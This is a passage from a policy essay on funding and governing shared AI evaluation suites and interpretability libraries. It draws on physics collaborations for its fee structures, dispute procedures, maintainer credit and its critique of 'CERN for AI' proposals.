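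This works best for results that a company wants to advertise. A chipmaker will pay to show that its chips are fast, and a chatbot maker may pay for a good safety grade. But an AI company has little reason to buy an official finding that its model can break into computer systems, so tests of dangerous abilities need a different customer, most likely a government. According to Founders Pledge, which advises donors, the British, American and EU bodies that test AI have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise even for their basic duties. A contract could pay for the upkeep of the tests they use. A government could also ask companies that bid for its AI contracts to supply results from a particular release.

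### Versions, disputes and prizes

ATLAS can tell its analysts which muon calibration to use because its reviewers can block the analysts' papers. Inspect Evals has no such power over its users. When somebody updates an entry in its register to a newer version of a test, Inspect Evals treats them as vouching for that version and notifies the test's listed maintainers. Users then have an approved version but don't have to use it.

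MLCommons goes further with its AILuminate test. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid people to publish results from the practice versions or to compare official results from different versions or languages. Anyone who quotes an official grade must give the version, the language and the date they looked it up. MLCommons' suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into a public practice set and a hidden official one, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. A company can study the practice questions as much as it likes, but it has to go to MLCommons for a result it can publish.

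Abbas and colleagues want a trusted central protocol for private test sets and a shared database of evaluation results, because organisations waste computing power by repeating each other's runs. The database could give organisations a reason to contribute by letting them see others' results only after adding their own, somewhat like a collaboration's internal data. The companies with the most interesting results would be the most reluctant to add them, so government institutes and independent testers would probably have to start the database.

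MLPerf has a dispute procedure that competitors accept. Under its 2024 rules, companies submit their results on a Friday and spend the next week checking each other's and filing objections. They first try to settle an objection between themselves. If they fail, a review committee looks for "grudging consensus", and if that fails too, each submitting organisation has one vote. Chairs who have not submitted results break ties, and if none of them will, a random number generator decides. The committee can waive errors that change performance by less than 2 per cent. MLPerf publishes the results less than four weeks after submission.

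MLPerf lets companies vote on objections to their own results because competitors fill the committee and their interests are supposed to balance. That is reasonable for a speed test, where one company's inflated score hurts the others. In a safety test, though, all the companies might prefer an easier version. A safety suite could copy MLPerf's deadlines and order of steps, but people without a model in the test should have the final vote.

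Technical awards are the easiest rule to copy because they don't require anyone to comply. A funder could give £10,000 for a year of good repair work, about two-thirds of the $20,000 that Duong received for seven months on Inspect. But a prize arrives after the work is done, so it mostly helps people who could afford to do the work without it.

### An agreement for an evaluation suite

Arcadia Impact needed at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently a week, to meet its reply deadlines for Inspect Evals. If ten researchers at user organisations each gave the seven hours a week that LIGO asks of its groups' members, they would supply 70 hours, just above that minimum. If each worked 45 weeks a year, the average would fall to about 61 hours, and it would take twelve researchers to exceed 68.

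The 68 hours also left out urgent requests, some from prominent users who needed an answer within about a day. Arcadia Impact planned for its six staff to work a total of 109 to 133 hours a week, including management and improvements to the tests. Twelve researchers giving seven hours each couldn't replace that team, but they could take on much of the routine work.

The full team would cost about £360,000 a year. Twelve user organisations could cover that with £30,000 each, which is about $40,500 at the exchange rate implied by Arcadia Impact's figures. A large AI company would hardly notice the cost, but a small nonprofit might have to give up part of a researcher's post. An agreement could set fees by size, as MLCommons does:

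| Payer | Number | Yearly fee each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company or government institute | 4 | £60,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium-sized company or testing organisation | 4 | £22,500 | £90,000 |
| Small nonprofit or start-up | 4 | £7,500 | £30,000 |
| University group | Any | Nothing | £0 |
| All payers | | | £360,000 |

The hardest part is finding twelve organisations to pay. AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND are obvious candidates, so the plan needs eight more, including at least two large companies. Everyone could still use the code for free. Paying organisations would get a guaranteed reply to urgent requests within a day, a vote on priorities, and official results from a hidden test set run by the maintainers. A government institute that can't pay membership dues could buy the same service through a contract.

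The agreement should state fees before value added tax. That tax helped to shrink Arcadia Impact's team in 2025. New members could also pay a joining fee equal to three months' dues. Fees from all twelve would create a £90,000 reserve, enough to run the suite for three months. If members paid as promptly as ATLAS's funders did in 2022, the suite would end its first year about £49,000 short, which the reserve would cover.

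These sums pay for staff but not for running the tests. If it cost $100 to recheck each of the 120 older tests against a current model, one round would cost $12,000 and four rounds a year $48,000, about a tenth of the staff budget. AI companies could contribute in kind by providing free use of their models.

For credit, the maintainers could publish a short paper with each major release, perhaps once a year. LIGO's two-part author list would suit it. The people who led the release would sign first, followed alphabetically by everyone who had spent at least 60 hours in the past year on reviewing, repairs or answering users. Each person would describe their work in two or three sentences, with links, and someone would check a few of these descriptions at random. Maintainers who leave would stay on the list for another year. The paper would also cite the researchers who invented the tests, so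 that they still get credit when people cite the suite.

Suppose a company complains that a test of deception counts harmless role-play as lying. It files an objection with examples. The maintainers and the test's author reply within three days, the deadline Arcadia Impact already set for fault reports. If they disagree, three people from organisations that don't build models examine the test and decide within two weeks. The company can show them logs in confidence, much as MLPerf keeps its committee's discussions private. Either side can then ask for a vote of the member organisations. Each has one vote whatever it pays, but model developers don't vote on scoring. The test stays available during the dispute and is marked as disputed in the register.

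The agreement must also plan for maintainers leaving. Two people should know how to repair each important part, and a host organisation should hold the passwords and publishing rights. Staff would give three months' notice where their contracts allow it, and their successors would start before they leave. A three-month overlap would cost about £30,000, based on about £120,000 for a year of full-time work. If the outside author of a registered test doesn't reply for three months, the maintainers would label the test unmaintained and look for a new owner before removing it from the official set.

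The members would need to agree in advance on what counts as failure. The clearest sign would be missing the reply deadlines more than a fifth of the time for two quarters in a row. Other signs would be members checking the tests privately again because they don't trust them, one person doing more than half the reviews, or two organisations getting different scores on the same version and nobody finding out why within a month. Money problems would also be a warning, such as two large payers being late in the same year. If several of these happened together, the members should consider closing the hidden test set and maintaining fewer tests.

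### Why an interpretability library is different

A library such as TransformerLens doesn't produce scores that its maintainers could certify, or contain test questions they could keep private. They could trademark the name, but researchers don't need official approval to record what happens inside a model. Many of the library's users are students and academics who couldn't pay a fee.

Research funders have more influence over these users. If the funders of the Alignment Project set aside 1 per cent of its £27 million for the shared software its researchers use, they would have £270,000, enough for about six years of work at the $5,000 a month that Meyer asked for in 2025. Such a fund could also cover a handover, which a two-month grant can't. It would need a simple way of deciding which libraries to support, such as counting the grantees who report using each one.

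CMS has a rule that whoever supplies equipment helps to maintain it, and a similar rule could apply to companies that release open models. Each company would write the adapter that connects its model to the library and repair it when the model's code changes. The company already knows the model and benefits when outsiders study it. The library's maintainers couldn't enforce this rule, but they could list which companies support their own models and give lower priority to requests from the others.

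Disputes should be rarer than in physics collaborations, because anyone can compare an adapter's output with the original model's. A change of defaults, like the one in version 3 of TransformerLens, matters more, so journals and conferences could ask authors to state the library's version and how they loaded the model. A labour quota makes little sense for a project with two main maintainers, who would spend more time running it than it saved them.

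### Monoculture, delay and paid staff

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure and create "evaluation monocultures that miss important capability dimensions". They add that the push for common standards might discourage new methods. If twelve organisations run the same tests, they may all overlook an ability that nobody wrote a test for, and their agreement will make the result look stronger than it is. A company also has more reason to train its models towards a test when everyone uses it.

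Physicists limit this risk by building more than one detector. They know there is a problem with the measured mass of the W boson only because CDF and CMS measured it independently. A suite's members could pay a second group to write its own version of the few tests that most influence decisions to release a model. The second group would work from a description of the ability being tested, without seeing the first group's questions or code. If a model scored 70 per cent on one version and 55 per cent on the other, with 320 questions in each, the gap would be about four times its standard error. Chance would be unlikely to explain it, so someone would have to find out whether one version was faulty or the two measured different things.

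AISI, Apollo, METR and Anthropic's Petri all rely on Inspect, so a second version of a test built on the same framework could share the same hidden fault. At least a few second versions should run on different software. Independent work is much more useful when people compare the results than when each organisation checks the tests privately, as several did in 2025. Comparing results still wouldn't reveal an ability that neither group thought to test, so the suite also needs an easy way for outsiders to add unusual tests, and the present register provides one.

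Formal rules can also be too slow for AI. MLPerf's working groups start choosing benchmarks about 28 weeks before a round, add at most two per round, and normally hold rounds six months apart. The process can keep up to some extent, as the September 2025 round included a new test based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released that January, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). But the most popular test, with 24 submitters, still used Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Companies like old tests because they can compare new results with earlier ones.

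A seven-month schedule is too slow for someone who has two weeks to test a model before its release. The strict rules on versions and disputes should therefore cover only a small core of perhaps 20 tests whose results organisations compare with one another. Researchers could register or change other tests at any time. The members would need to review the core at least twice a year and remove tests that every model passes or whose questions have leaked.

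ATLAS's thinly spread computing operations showed that there is a strong case for paid staff over quotas. Reviewing a test requires someone who remembers the last ten faults, and a researcher who works on it one day a week will take longer to learn them. The 68 hours, split equally among twelve organisations, come to about six hours a week each, and many companies would find it simpler to pay for staff.

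Some unpaid or seconded work is still useful, as Geant4's embedded developers and METR's contributions to Inspect show. An agreement could let a member pay part of its fee by lending an experienced engineer for at least three months, the minimum stay for LIGO's fellows. Short, scattered contributions would still be welcome but wouldn't reduce the fee. Coding agents may have changed how many hours the work takes since Arcadia Impact made its estimate in September 2025.

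### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Most people who call for a "CERN for AI" mean a central laboratory like the one that runs the collider, not a collaboration of institutes like ATLAS. A laboratory would cost far more. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from a Brussels think tank, proposed spending €30 billion to €35 billion over three years on a laboratory that would build its own advanced models, with one central site for researchers and up to five for computers. The laboratory's yearly budget would be more than 20,000 times what the suite above needs.

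Other proposals use the label differently. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a single facility for training the most advanced models, alongside an agency to monitor other computing. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favoured merging the leading AI efforts into one secure project. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants publicly funded AI systems for academics, with free basic access and an application process for larger projects. He wrote after an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He fears that companies will give the best tools only to researchers they employ or select, and that researchers can't be sure their unpublished ideas will stay private.

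Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, say the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" of existing European institutions. They would let programme directors fund outside teams for fixed periods, and would keep sensitive work with in-house staff. At least a quarter of the computing and staff budget would go to basic research, such as interpretability. This is closer to distributed work, but the directors would choose the projects, whereas ATLAS's institutes elect the leaders and share the upkeep.

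The proposal most like a physics collaboration may be the "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which would bring together leading researchers and engineers to work on safety. The paper also describes three other possible institutions, which would build expert consensus, set international standards and widen access to advanced AI.

European leaders have compared networks of supercomputers to CERN, which annoys some of the idea's supporters. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue that these plans lack what made CERN succeed: a binding treaty, independence from industry and individual countries, a council with scientific and political delegates, stable long-term money, a single site, and visiting scientists who take their knowledge home. The list explains CERN's durability well, but a software project needs little of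 it. It needs an organisation to sign contracts, employ people and collect fees, and an existing nonprofit can do that without a treaty. Their insistence on public money is harder to dismiss. The agreement above takes fees from AI companies, and its limits on how companies vote protect its independence less well than public money would.

A central laboratory might be able to negotiate access to companies' most advanced models and let researchers compare them, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. Tool builders can't easily get that access themselves. Researchers would then share the models much as physicists share a collider, and the laboratory could ask them for maintenance work in return for time on the models. But the laboratory would depend on the companies for access, and Chatham House warns that the companies could come to dominate the laboratory. It also notes that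 sharing models could weaken their security, and that safety researchers might learn less if they worked far from the companies that build them. Interpretability research may avoid some of these problems, since much of it doesn't need the latest models.

Chatham House adds that large scientific projects often run late and over budget, though it is easier to add computers in stages than to build a collider that way. Starting an international body is also arguably harder now than after the Second World War, because most leading AI companies are in the United States or China. Some critics oppose the whole idea because they think AI safety needs enforceable limits more than research. They would rather governments agreed on what AI systems must never do and created an agency to inspect them. That is a serious argument against spending €30 billion on a new laboratory, but a weak one against a shared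 evaluation suite, because the inspectors would also need reliable tests.
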